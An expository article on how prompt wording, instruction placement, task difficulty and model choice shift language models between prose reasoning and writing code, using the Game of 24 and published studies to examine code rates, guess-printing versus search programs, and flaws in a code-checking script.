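# How small prompt changes shift language models between code and prose, and what this means for evaluating reasoning

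## Answering in prose and answering by running code

A large language model is a program that continues text. It answers a question one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The answer may be an explanation in ordinary language that ends in a result, or a computer program, usually in Python, that other software runs to get the result. Current models can do both, and either is sensible for many questions about arithmetic, logic or planning. Textual reasoning means working through the problem in words without running a program. Answer mode refers to whether an answer comes from textual reasoning or code, and a model's code rate is the share of its answers that use code.

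A language model's test score can depend on whether it answers in prose or by running code, and that can depend on prompt wording unrelated to how hard the question is.

The Game of 24, a number puzzle, makes the difference easy to see. A player gets four whole numbers and must use each exactly once to make 24 by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with brackets allowed. For example, a solution for 4, 9, 10 and 13 is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). The solution for 1, 3, 4 and 6 is less obvious. It is 6/(1 − 3/4).

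### What goes into a test

The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to answer. Chat models usually take it in two parts. The system prompt holds standing instructions from the developer or tester, and the user message holds the question. The same instruction can go in either part. In *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) tested both placements with the instructions that come with AutoGen, a framework for applications in which several models work together. Those instructions cover when to write code and when to rely on language.

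A prompt can also lead a model to write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Testers used to get these steps by putting worked examples in the prompt. Reasoning models released since late 2024 write long chains of thought without such examples.

At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At 0, the software always takes the most likely token, and higher values increase the chance of drawing a less likely one. Two runs of the same prompt can therefore diverge early, and one may produce an explanation while the other produces a program.

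A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the success rate is the share of attempts that satisfy the rule. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used 100 fairly hard Game of 24 puzzles from 4nums, a website that lists the 1,362 solvable hands among the 1,820 possible ones. An answer succeeded if it was a valid equation, equalled 24 and used each number exactly once. With a chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, had a success rate of 4.0%, averaged over 100 samples per puzzle. Yet for 49% of the puzzles, at least one of the same model's 100 samples was right. Neither success rate is much evidence about present models, since the experiment dates from May 2023.

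The harness is the software around the model in a test. It supplies the prompts and any tools, enforces time limits, extracts the answer from the output and grades it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an evaluation harness, which runs and grades the tasks, from an agent harness, which lets the model call tools and act on what they return; "harness" on its own covers both. A second experiment by Yao and colleagues shows how much the harness can matter. Their software prompted GPT-4 to suggest possible next steps in a puzzle and then to rate them, kept the five most promising and repeated the process. The success rate rose from 4% to 74% with no change to the model, and GPT-4 wrote no code.

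The most important tool here is the code interpreter, which runs the code a model writes and returns the output. The model can then write more text or code until it settles on an answer. Such tools complicate testing. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) leaves tests of tool-using agents out of its best-practice document because they raise further questions of method, including how to design the agent harness and configure the sandbox, the closed-off environment in which the agent works.

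### Solving the puzzle in words

Someone trying to make 24 from 1, 3, 4 and 6 in words will probably start from 6 × 4 = 24, then have to fit in the 1 and 3, which gives 6 × 4 + 3 − 1 = 26 or 6 × 4 − 3 + 1 = 22. Other attempts come closer, such as 6 × 3 + 4 + 1 = 23 and (6 + 1) × 3 + 4 = 25. Adjusting these doesn't give 24, because the solution, 6 ÷ (1 − 3/4) = 6 ÷ 1/4 = 24, uses a fraction. In *Solving the 24 problem*, Collingridge repeats a story about a teacher who offers a class pizza if it can make every number from 1 to 24 from these four. Classes usually get from 1 to 23 within half an hour, but none has won the pizza.

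Of the 36 possible first steps (six pairs of numbers, and six ways to combine each pair), only 3 ÷ 4 can lead to 24. Yao and colleagues found that around 60% of GPT-4's chains of thought on the harder puzzles had already failed after the first step, or about three words. A model that gets stuck can go back and try another start, as a person can, but it has to keep track in its own text of what it has already tried.

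Reasoning models of 2025 did go back and try again, but not in an orderly way. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) had such models solve the game in a fixed written format so that software could check each attempt. Given 2, 8, 12 and 13, one model repeatedly wrote 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 before finding 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another alternated between two expressions about 90 times until it ran out of tokens without giving an answer. In other runs, a model broke the rules by using the same number twice.

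Lu and colleagues also give a simple model of why careless search can look fine for a while. Picture the search as a tree with two branches at each decision, *d* decisions deep, with *m* solutions among the endpoints. Suppose that at each decision the searcher overlooks one of the branches with some probability, and let *q* be the probability that it does not. Its chance of finding at least one solution is then

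1 − (1 − *q*^(*d*−1))^*m*.

With *q* = 0.9 and ten decisions, a searcher finds a lone solution about 39% of the time. The rate rises to 98% if there are eight solutions, and falls to 14% if there is one solution but twenty decisions. So the fault will hardly show up on a benchmark of shallow puzzles with many solutions. The formula treats the omissions as independent, which real ones surely are not, so it is best taken as an illustration.

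### Solving it with a program

A program can avoid the bookkeeping problem by testing everything. The four numbers can stand in 24 orders. Three operators go between them, each one of four, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 choices. Finally there are five ways to place the brackets, that is, five orders in which to carry out the three operations. That gives 24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680 candidates, and this short Python program goes through all of them:

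```python
from itertools import permutations, product

shapes = ["(({0}{4}{1}){5}{2}){6}{3}",
          "({0}{4}({1}{5}{2})){6}{3}",
          "({0}{4}{1}){5}({2}{6}{3})",
          "{0}{4}(({1}{5}{2}){6}{3})",
          "{0}{4}({1}{5}({2}{6}{3}))"]

for nums in permutations([1, 3, 4, 6]):
    for ops in product("+-*/", repeat=3):
        for shape in shapes:
            expr = shape.format(*nums, *ops)
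            try:
                if abs(eval(expr) - 24) < 1e-6:
                    print(expr)
            except ZeroDivisionError:
                pass
```

The five strings at the top are the five bracketings, with slots 0 to 3 for the numbers and 4 to 6 for the operators. The loops fill in the slots, compute the value and print any expression that comes to 24. For these numbers, exactly one of the 7,680 candidates works, so the program prints a single line, `6/(1-(3/4))`. The search takes a fraction of a second and doesn't depend on good guesses. The same program handles any other four numbers.

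The program still has to be correct. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024), a paper on the same game, puts the number of possibilities at 4! × 4³ = 1,536, which covers the orders and the operators but not the brackets. Collingridge shows that a program built on that count works strictly from left to right, so it can never compute 1 − 3/4 first and then divide 6 by the result. For 1, 3, 4 and 6 it would find nothing, and a model that relied on it would wrongly answer that the puzzle has no solution.

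### How code became a way to answer questions

Having language models answer reasoning questions by writing programs took hold in November 2022, when two groups published nearly the same method. The prompt in *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) contained worked examples with short Python programs as solutions. OpenAI's code-trained Codex then wrote a program for the new question, and a Python interpreter ran it. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, this method solved 72.0% of the problems, compared with 65.6% when the same model used a chain of thought.

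The gap was much wider when the problems had larger numbers. Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits, and chain-of-thought accuracy fell to 23.1%, while the programs still solved 61.2%. They compared the chains of thought for 25 questions with and without the large numbers. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 cases, which suggests that the model mostly understood the problem and got the arithmetic wrong.

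Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, also argued that the model should express its reasoning as a program and leave the calculation to an interpreter. Their example is a calculation that repeats 50 times. A model that gets each addition right with 90% probability has less than a 1% chance of getting all 50 right, whereas a program can do the calculation with a loop of a few lines. Across eight benchmarks of word problems and financial questions, their method beat chain-of-thought prompting by about 12 percentage points on average.

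These models now look weak, so the size of the gains is mainly of historical interest, but the practice has continued. *Code to Think, Think to Code*, a survey by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), places both methods at the start of a line of research. Later work in that line mixed code with explanation in one answer and fed the results of each run back into the reasoning. Code interpreters build the same loop into the products people use.

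### Did the code produce the answer?

"The model used code" can mean several things, and it helps to take them apart into three questions.

The code rate measures only whether the model writes code. This is the easiest question to settle, because code is easy to spot in the output.

The program above computes the answer itself. But a model can also work out 6/(1 − 3/4) in words, or guess it, and then write a program that only prints that expression. Code that itself computes or searches for the answer is symbolic code, and code that only prints or checks a guess made in prose is text-like code. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues show GPT-3.5 producing one of each for these same four numbers. Chen, Ma and colleagues noticed the problem in 2022, when the method was new. They found that a model with no worked examples to copy could slip back into reasoning in the comments, the lines that Python ignores.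 To counter this, they made the `#` sign, which opens a comment, slightly less probable.

When a model answers with code, its score depends on whether the harness runs that code. Without an interpreter, the model has to predict what its own program would print, which is textual reasoning in another notation. When Gao and colleagues had Codex both write the program and state the result, with no interpreter, the success rate on GSM8K dropped from 72.0% to 23.2%. Nearly all of the benefit therefore came from the interpreter. The harness's settings also matter. In most of the conditions that Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues tested, the harness extracted the program from the model's answer and ran it with a limit of 30 seconds. A program that needed longer counted as a failure, even if its logic was sound.

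For the puzzle with 1, 3, 4 and 6, at least four routes lead to the same correct line:

| Route to 6/(1 − 3/4) | Model writes code | Code does the computing | Harness runs the code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial and error in words | no | no | no |
| Trial and error in words, then a program that prints the result | yes | no | yes |
| A search program, whose output the model predicts | yes | no | no |
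| A search program, whose output comes from the interpreter | yes | yes | yes |

An evaluator who sees only the final answer cannot tell these four routes apart, and the grader will mark them all correct. Separating them requires what Anthropic calls the transcript, the complete record of an attempt, including the model's output, its tool calls and their results. A log of tool calls alone would show whether Python ran, but the program that searches and the program that prints a guess would both appear in it as one successful run, so somebody would still have to read the code.

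## What changes whether a model writes code

At least four things affect whether a model answers a question with code: the instructions in the prompt, where they appear, how hard the question is, and which model is answering. Chen and colleagues measured all four in *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, released in October 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Later work is narrower, and most of it counts calls to tools other than a Python interpreter.

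### Fourteen tasks, seven ways of asking

A Python program can solve each of their 14 tasks, though some of the programs are hard to write. Five tasks come from mathematics: multiplying whole numbers, the Game of 24, school word problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard), and two sets from the MATH benchmark, on geometry and on counting and probability. Four are logic problems in words, such as working out a date or ordering objects from clues. The other five are counting the letters in a word, stacking blocks in a given order (Blocksworld), planning a robot's path, and two box-moving problems, BoxLift and BoxNet.

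The six models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Mistral's Mixtral-8x7b. o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was tested on only five of the tasks. Each task had more than 300 trials. If the true code rate were 50%, chance would rarely move the rate measured over 300 independent trials by more than six percentage points, so the large differences below are not noise.

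Chen and colleagues compared seven ways of posing each question. The first gave the model only the question, as worded in the original dataset. Two others added a one-line instruction to answer with text (forced text) or with code (forced code). A variant of forced code asked for a step-by-step analysis and then a program. Two more added the AutoGen instructions, either as the system prompt or joined to the question. The last gave the model only the question and a code interpreter, which was available only for the three GPT models. Conditions that let the model choose between text and code, as the question alone does with or without an interpreter, are called free choice.

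In the six conditions without an interpreter, the GPT models had these code rates:

| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question alone | 6.6% | 6.0% | 0.5% |
| Forced text | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forced code | 92.3% | 99.8% | 98.6% |
| Analysis first, then code | 89.3% | 99.5% | 91.9% |
| AutoGen instructions as system prompt | 6.6% | 7.3% | 0.2% |
| AutoGen instructions joined to the question | 63.2% | 79.7% | 61.4% |

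The rates are averages over 12 tasks, excluding BoxLift and BoxNet because the paper doesn't split their answers into code and prose. Rates on individual tasks vary widely. GPT-4o's 6.6% on the plain question comes entirely from path planning, where 79% of its answers contained code. o1-preview was similar, with code in 89% of its path planning answers and none in the Game of 24 or Blocksworld. Something about path planning evidently leads these models to write code, even without an added hint.

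### The same instructions in a different place

The AutoGen instructions suggest code for some situations but do not require it. They had almost no effect as a system prompt. GPT-4o's code rate was 6.6%, the same as for the question alone, and GPT-3.5's was 0.2%. Adding the same instructions to the question itself raised the rates to 63.2% for GPT-4o and 61.4% for GPT-3.5.

GPT-4o's overall code rate was 63.2%, but its rate on individual tasks ranged from 0% to 100%. It wrote programs for every multiplication problem, every Game of 24 puzzle and 97% of the date questions, but for only about half of the geometry problems and never in Blocksworld. For counting letters, the paper records no code and 100% correct answers, which is odd because the same model got 71% right when forced to answer in text and 100% when forced to write code. If the entry is a mistake and those answers were programs,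 GPT-4o's overall code rate would be 71.5%.

The joined-prompt figures for the other two GPT models are also uncertain. Adding up the paper's task-by-task results gives about 52% for GPT-4o-mini and 50% for GPT-3.5, but its summary table lists 79.7% and 61.4%. Both sets of figures still show a large increase from almost zero.

The even larger apparent effect in Claude 3 Sonnet and Mixtral-8x7b, from 1% or less to about 93% and 82% respectively, may not be reliable. Their results with the AutoGen system prompt match those for the question alone to two decimal places on both BoxLift and BoxNet. Separate runs with different prompts would be very unlikely to match that closely, so the system prompt may never have reached these models. The GPT models' results differ between the two conditions, so they are the ones to rely on.

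### An order to use code

The instruction for forced code was a single line, "Use code to answer the following question". Chen and colleagues write that the models always obeyed it. This is true of the GPT models on multiplication and the Game of 24, the two tasks they were discussing, but not of the whole experiment. In Blocksworld, GPT-4o used code in 7% of its answers, Claude 3 Sonnet in 14% and o1-preview in 36%, while the other three models always used it. o1-preview also answered 30% of the Game of 24 puzzles in prose.

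GPT-4o followed the instruction to use code even less often when it was also asked to analyse the problem first. Its code rate fell to zero in Blocksworld and to 72% in the Game of 24, perhaps because it had already reached an answer in its analysis and had little left to program. The instruction to use text worked better. None of the GPT models wrote code under it, and o1-preview did so in only 6% of its path plans.

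Evaluators who label results "with code" because the prompt asked for code may therefore mislabel some of them, and nearly all of them on a task like Blocksworld.

### What a paraphrase test can hide

Some of these prompt changes are paraphrases, which make the same request in other words. Others move the same words to a different place in the prompt, and others change the instruction, such as from "use text" to "use code". None of them changes the task, so they can all reveal prompt sensitivity, which is a change in a model's answers or scores when the prompt changes but the task does not. However, a model should switch to code when the user asks for code. A switch is much harder to justify when the prompt has only been paraphrased or rearranged, because the request is still the same.

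Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the AutoGen instructions, which turned one long paragraph into numbered sections with much the same advice. When the instructions were joined to the question, the original scored 74.8 and the rewrite 74.4. When they were used as the system prompt, the original scored 67.7 and the rewrite 68.5. Chen and colleagues call these differences negligible, so wording seems to matter little here.

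Those scores are averages of averages, however. For each task *i*, the authors take the success rate *s* under condition *j* and divide it by the best success rate that any condition reached on that task. A model's score for the condition is the mean over its *N* tasks:

score(*j*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *s*(*i*, *j*) / max *s*(*i*).

They then average over the models. The result contains no code rate, and a gain on one task can cancel a loss on another.

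In the same paper, GPT-4o scored 80.6 on this measure with the question alone and 80.3 when the prompt required code, a smaller difference than the paraphrase made. Yet its code rate rose from 6.6% to 92.3%. Its success rate rose from 24% to 100% on counting letters, but fell from 90% to 64% on date questions and from 69% to 30% on BoxLift.

The paraphrase test suggests that one particular rewrite made little difference to overall performance. It doesn't show whether the rewrite caused shifts between code and prose within tasks. Measuring how often these models wrote code on each task under both versions would have answered that question for them.

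### Newer models under reworded prompts

No published study appears to measure how often models from 2025 or 2026 write Python when the same request is worded differently. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) comes closest, but it covers tools other than Python. It tested six open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), four of them released in 2025. The models could call ready-made programs that count the atoms in a molecule, read a graph or a musical score, look up rows in a table, or do arithmetic. Each question had five wordings, none of which mentioned the tools. A separate text described the tools and how to call them.

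On questions about molecules, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B called a tool in 84% of runs on average, but the rate differed by 43 points between the wordings with the most and the fewest calls. One question asked how many non-hydrogen atoms a molecule has. The model called the tool and answered correctly under four wordings. Under the fifth, which showed the molecule before the question, it counted in prose, ran out of tokens and got the answer wrong. Randomness explains little of the spread, since the main runs always took the most likely token and a repeat at temperature 0.7 gave nearly the same spread, 40 points.

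Each of these wordings ends with its own demand about the form of the answer. One asks the model to respond with the option letter only. Taken literally, that rules out a tool call, so it is arguably a change of instruction rather than a paraphrase. Qwen2.5-72B, an older and larger model added to some tests, called a tool in at least 61% of runs under four wordings and in at most 3% under this one. When every wording ended with the same sentence, it called a tool every time. The same correction reduced Llama-3.1-8B's spread across wordings on graph questions from 69 points to 9.

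The correction did much less for Qwen3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-4, whose spreads on molecules fell from 43 to 35 points and from 27 to 21, respectively. Most of the variation in these two models therefore came from other differences in wording or order that left the request unchanged. Rewording the description of the tools also changed how often Phi-4 called them. Its average call rate on molecules was 50% with the original description and 94% and 64% with two others. The models hardly agreed on which of the five wordings produced the most calls, so no single wording was bad for all of them.

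Placement mattered again, but its effect varied by model. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski moved the tool description into the system prompt, Qwen3-8B called a tool for every molecule question under every wording, while Llama-3.1-8B's spread across wordings grew from 22 to 52 points. The weakness of system prompts in the 2024 results evidently doesn't hold in general.

The format of the tool call also mattered. In the main experiment, the model typed each call as a line of plain text. With the built-in tool-calling format, three models called a tool on every molecule question, whatever the wording. The mathematics problems, where the tools were a calculator and an equation solver, come closest to the arithmetic for which models write Python. On these problems, the built-in format made Qwen3-8B more sensitive to wording. Its call rate ranged from 24% to 84%, a spread of 60 points, up from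 9 with plain-text calls.

A model's tool-call rate can also stay steady across wordings while the model switches between calling a tool and not calling one on individual questions. Mistral-Small-24B's rate on graph questions varied by only six percentage points, but on 38% of those questions it called a tool under some wordings and not under others. The 2024 paraphrase test did not include code rates, and even those would have been incomplete evidence without an item-by-item comparison.

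None of this carries over directly to code, because a model can call an atom-counting program in one line but has to write a program before it can use a Python interpreter. The models were also far from the strongest available. Within the Qwen3 family, models with at least 14 billion parameters called tools at nearly the same rate under every wording, at least on molecules, graphs and music. Larger current models may well be less sensitive to wording, though the Qwen2.5-72B result suggests that size alone doesn't ensure this.

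### One verb and the text around it

Changing one verb in a coding request can change how a model responds. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models pairs of coding requests that differed only in a word such as "write" or "discuss". The model opened its response with a tool call when asked to "write" but replied in text when asked to "discuss". The researchers kept only pairs that showed this contrast, so the pairs don't measure how common it is. A different response is often appropriate, since discussing a function is a different task from writing it.

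They also tested the text surrounding the request. An agent's prompt usually contains a description of its role, a list of tools and a template for formatting calls. With all three in place, Qwen3-8B's average probability of opening with a tool call was 85% for a neutral request and 0.4% for a request to analyse. Both probabilities were practically zero without the template and above 99% with the template alone. The template had more influence here than the user's request, though few evaluators would think of it as an instruction about whether to use a tool.

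Gong and colleagues also found that changing Qwen3-8B's internal activity could change whether it called a tool. They measured the average difference in activity at one layer between the "write" and "discuss" requests. When they added this difference while the model processed the "discuss" requests, every response began with a tool call. Subtracting it during the "write" requests stopped every call. The effect was weaker in long simulated customer-service conversations, where adding the difference produced calls in 70% of the turns that would have been text, and subtracting it removed 37% of the calls. So at least in this model, something that controls tool use is separable from the content of the task.

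### Harder questions bring more code

Multiplication is a good way to test how difficulty affects whether a model writes code, because the numbers can grow while the wording stays the same. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o with a code interpreter multiplied small numbers in prose and very large ones with code, and got both right. It made errors on numbers in between, where it often still used prose but could no longer multiply reliably that way.

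In the main experiment, GPT-4o made errors only when it answered in prose. It used code for 77% of the multiplications and got all of them right. It answered the other 23% in prose, getting 7% of the total right and 16% wrong. A test with only very small or very large numbers would have missed the problem, and the overall score of 84% depends on how many questions used mid-sized numbers.

In the Game of 24, the researchers made the puzzles harder by adding more numbers to combine. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 wrote code for most puzzles, and more often as the puzzles grew. GPT-4o used prose throughout. The researchers say that in further tests, left out of the paper, GPT-4o turned to code only when the puzzles were extremely complex. Greater difficulty thus makes these models more likely to write code, but the point at which they switch depends heavily on the task.

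Difficulty itself may not be the cause. Long numbers are also a visible cue, and a model could learn to write code whenever they appear, without estimating whether it could solve the problem in prose. The Game of 24 lacks this cue because its numbers stay small even in hard puzzles.

### Smaller models and the overconfidence hypothesis

With a code interpreter and the plain question, the three GPT models had average code rates of 42% (GPT-4o), 67% (GPT-4o-mini) and 65% (GPT-3.5) over the same 12 tasks. Here are the rates by task, added up from the paper's results:

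| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplication | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Game of 24 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Path planning | 100% | 100% | 64% |
| Counting letters | 90% | 100% | 91% |
| Blocksworld | 0% | 23% | 70% |
| Dates | 57% | 100% | 57% |
| Web of Lies (true or false statements) | 0% | 80% | 13% |
| Ordering objects | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Following directions | 15% | 100% | 77% |
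| GSM-Hard | 84% | 0% | 97% |
| Geometry | 24% | 0% | 47% |
| Counting and probability | 55% | 0% | 61% |

The smaller models wrote code more readily on most tasks, enough for GPT-3.5 to outperform GPT-4o in the Game of 24. But GPT-4o-mini wrote no code on the last three tasks, all mathematical, where GPT-4o often did. "Smaller" is also an imprecise label, since GPT-3.5 is older than the other two and OpenAI has not published the models' sizes or how it trained each of them to use the interpreter.

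Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to larger models' overconfidence in their textual reasoning, which leads them to answer in prose when code would work better. Overconfidence would also explain the errors on mid-sized multiplications, but it remains a hypothesis because the comparison between models did not measure confidence.

Another result in the same paper counts against the idea that GPT-4o overtrusts its prose the most. In one method the paper proposes, the model is asked to rate from 0 to 10 how confident it is of solving the task with code and with text, and then to use the mode with the higher score, starting with text if the scores are close. GPT-4o used code more often than the other models, though overtrusting its prose the most should have made it use code less. In the Game of 24 it wrote code for 68% of the puzzles, and GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 for 3% each. In multiplication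 the rates were 81%, 33% and 15%.

The result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the hypothesis, in which GPT-4o writes prose because it rates its prose too highly, but it is not conclusive. The rating prompt presents code as an option, which may raise the code rate by itself, and the paper doesn't report the ratings. A model's stated confidence may also have little to do with why it writes code or prose when asked a plain question.

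A proper test of whether overconfidence or habit leads models to answer in prose would need three measurements for each question: the model's accuracy over repeated runs under forced text, its estimate beforehand of the probability that it will succeed in prose, and its code rate over repeated runs under free choice. If overconfidence is the cause, prose answers should cluster on questions where the model's estimate is well above its accuracy, and models with a larger gap should use less code. If the code rate instead follows surface features, such as the length of the numbers, or changes under a paraphrase while confidence stays the same, habit is the better explanation.

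An experiment that changes the model's confidence would be stronger. Testers could truthfully tell the model how often its prose answers to similar questions had been wrong, without changing the request. Its confidence should then fall and it should write code more often, mostly on questions of medium difficulty. Control prompts would need an unrelated message of the same length, since any added text might change whether the model answers in code or prose.

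Modrzejewski and Radzikowski cite two 2026 studies of tool calls, by Cheng and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues, that test whether a model detects, before it acts, that it needs a tool. If a model detects this and still answers in prose, overconfidence does not explain why it didn't use the tool.

Not all newer models follow the 2024 pattern of more capable models using less code. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, when free to choose whether to use code in ChatGPT, wrote and ran it in 20 of 30 attempts at a task about compact word graphs, typically for the complex algorithmic parts. *From Proof to Program* (2025) found that reasoning models used the interpreter far more often than other models on mathematics problems selected to encourage code, with usage rates of 99.8% for Claude Opus 4 and 73.7% for GPT-5.

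Tool use can also fall when a model reasons more. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski switched on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, its tool-call rate on molecules dropped from 84% to 12%. The drop may partly reflect their 2,048-token cap on reasoning, which most of the model's reasoning hit in a related test without tools.

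## Code that searches for an answer and code that prints a guess

GPT-4o answered every Game of 24 puzzle with a program under two of the prompts that Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues tested. It got 5% of the puzzles right with the line "Use code to answer the following question" and 88% with the AutoGen instructions joined to the question. The choice between code and prose can't explain this gap, because the model wrote code both times.

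Other models in the experiment show similar gaps. These are their success rates on the Game of 24 in conditions where every answer was a program:

| Model | "Use code" | Analysis first, then code | AutoGen instructions joined to the question | Question alone, with interpreter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 5% | – | 88% | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9% | – | – | 62% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 9% | 91% | 92% |
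| Claude 3 Sonnet | 4% | 34% | 5% | – |

A dash means that the model answered some puzzles in prose or that the researchers did not run the condition. The AutoGen instructions did not help Claude 3 Sonnet. Its best result, 69%, came from the prompt that asks a model to rate its confidence in code and in prose before answering, and it again wrote a program for every puzzle. So a prompt that gets good programs from one model may not get them from another.

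Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues attribute the low scores to text-like code. They report that models told to use code often worked out a guess in prose and wrote a program around it, but they give examples and no count. The scores allow a rough estimate of how often GPT-4o wrote programs that searched for an answer. If at least half of its search programs worked, a score of 5% means that at most 10% of its answers were searches. If programs that print a guess are right no more often than GPT-4o's prose, which solved 23% of the puzzles, the score of 88% means that at least 84% of the programs did something better than print a guess. A formatting fault that made the harness reject good programs could also produce a low score, but the examples point to guessing.

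Surprisingly, forced code did worse than prose, 5% against 23%. One likely reason is that a model writing prose can notice that an attempt comes to 22 and try another. When the guess is inside a program, the harness runs the program and treats its output as final.

### Two programs for 3, 5, 8 and 13

*CodeSteer* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up involving two of the same researchers, shows two programs that GPT-4o wrote for the same four numbers. One solution for those numbers is 5 × 8 − 13 − 3.

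With the AutoGen instructions, GPT-4o wrote a search much like the program in the first section, except that it stops at the first expression that equals 24. This hand is easy for a search, because the solution works from left to right and even a program that ignored brackets would find it.

The other prompt told GPT-4o to think of an algorithm and implement it in Python. GPT-4o listed the rules of the puzzle, wrote that after testing various combinations it had found (3 × 8) − (13 − 5) = 24, and then wrote a program to display this result. Without its comments, the program amounts to this:

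```python
a, b, c, d = 3, 5, 8, 13
result = a * c - (d - b)
print(result)
```

The program prints 16. The guess starts from 3 × 8, which is already 24, and then subtracts 13 − 5, which is 8. The program runs without an error and calculates the expression correctly, but it never checks whether the result is 24 or tries another expression. Even a correct guess would have printed only 24, when the puzzle asks for the equation.

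The second prompt explicitly asked for an algorithm and still got a guess. A different prompt scored 5%, so this pair doesn't directly explain that score. The earlier paper has a closer example, in which GPT-3.5 was given the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6 and told to write code. Its program prints (6 − 1) × (4 − 3) = 5, which is correct arithmetic but doesn't solve the puzzle.

The prompts behind these pairs also differ in what they ask for, as well as in phrasing. The AutoGen instructions tell the model to write complete code that the user won't need to modify, check the result of running it, think of a different approach if the task remains unsolved, and verify the answer. Any of these instructions could favour a search, but neither paper tests them separately.

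Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues tried two other ways of demanding code. One added the marker that opens a Python block to the end of the question, and the other used a system prompt telling the model to start its answer with that marker. The average score across tasks and models fell slightly, from 77.2 to 75.9 with the first and 75.5 with the second. As with the paraphrase test in the previous section, the code for a single task could have changed from searching to guessing without moving the average much.

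The paired programs show that GPT-4o could write both kinds of code for the same numbers, but not how often it did. Both papers call their examples representative without describing how they were chosen. *CodeSteer*'s Game of 24 scores for GPT-4o are identical to the earlier paper's in all six conditions the papers share, including the 88%, so they probably come from the same runs and aren't a second measurement of the gap.

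### Guesses with an interpreter

A code interpreter can show that a model's guess is wrong, but the model may just guess again. Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues compare two models' answers to the problem of making 24 from 1, 4, 6 and 12, which has the solution 12 × (6 − 4) × 1. GPT-3.5 wrote code that searched for a solution. GPT-4o-mini wrote short programs that each tested one expression from its prose, including (12 − 6) × 4 + 1, which is 25, and (6 × 4) − (12 − 1), which is 13.

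The interpreter helps here by catching bad arithmetic, but the search still takes place in prose. Both models used code for every puzzle, and GPT-3.5 solved 92% of them while GPT-4o-mini solved 62%. When the prompt also demanded code, GPT-3.5 still used code for every puzzle, but its success rate fell to 6%.

A program that just prints a guess gives the interpreter nothing to compute, so it misses most of the benefit of code. As mentioned in the first section, Codex scored 23.2% on grade-school problems without an interpreter. That was hardly better than the 19.7% Gao and colleagues measured when it answered directly, without reasoning.

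Models told to write code don't always guess. In *CodeSteer*, GPT-4o solved none of the Sudoku puzzles in prose, but solved all of them when told to analyse the problem and then write code. The programs must have computed the solutions rather than printed guesses, since GPT-4o found no correct answers in prose. With the same kind of prompt, it solved 11% of the Game of 24 problems. Perhaps GPT-4o is more inclined to guess when given four small numbers than when given a half-empty Sudoku grid.

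### A checker that looks for loops

To measure the kind of code directly, someone has to read the programs or write a rule that sorts them. Chen, Hao and colleagues wrote such a rule for CodeSteer, a system in which a small language model reviews a larger model's answers and writes prompts for further attempts. Their Symbolic Checker is an ordinary script that analyses each program and gives the small model a summary. It is meant to detect iteration, search, numeric handling, permutations and combinations.

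The script converts the program into a syntax tree, a structured list of its parts, and applies four rules:

- A `for` or `while` statement earns the label "searching".
- So does an import of `itertools`, the Python module that generates permutations and combinations.
- An arithmetic operation earns the label "numerical", and each one adds 0.25 to a complexity score.
- Certain string operations earn the label "symbolic". They include `eval`, which computes an expression stored as text, and formatted strings, which insert values into text.

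If the complexity score is below 2.0, the summary includes a warning that the code may not be complex enough for the task. The small model can ignore this warning.

Applied to the two programs for 3, 5, 8 and 13, the published rules give these results:

| Feature | Search program | Program that prints a guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loops | three | none |
| Import of `itertools` | present, but the rule misses it | none |
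| Arithmetic operations | one | three |
| `eval` or formatted strings | both | neither |
| Labels | searching, symbolic, numerical | numerical |

The labels separate the two programs well, but the arithmetic rule scores the wrong one higher. It gives 0.75 points to the program that prints a guess and 0.25 to the one that searches. The search program does nearly all its arithmetic inside text that `eval` computes, so the script counts only one operation, the subtraction of 24 from each result. For the search program to score higher overall, its loops and string operations have to make up the difference.

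The rule misses the import because of a small bug. It checks the first imported name for the word "itertools", but in `from itertools import permutations, product` that name is "permutations". A plain `import itertools` would have counted. The program still gets the same label because of its loops.

Some useless programs would pass the checker. One that tests three guesses in a row, with three operations each, scores 2.25 points from arithmetic alone, which is enough to avoid the warning. The checker would label GPT-3.5's useless program for 1, 3, 4 and 6 "symbolic" only because it prints its result with a formatted string. It also counts a loop as searching even if the loop searches the wrong candidates, as in a program for those numbers that never tries brackets.

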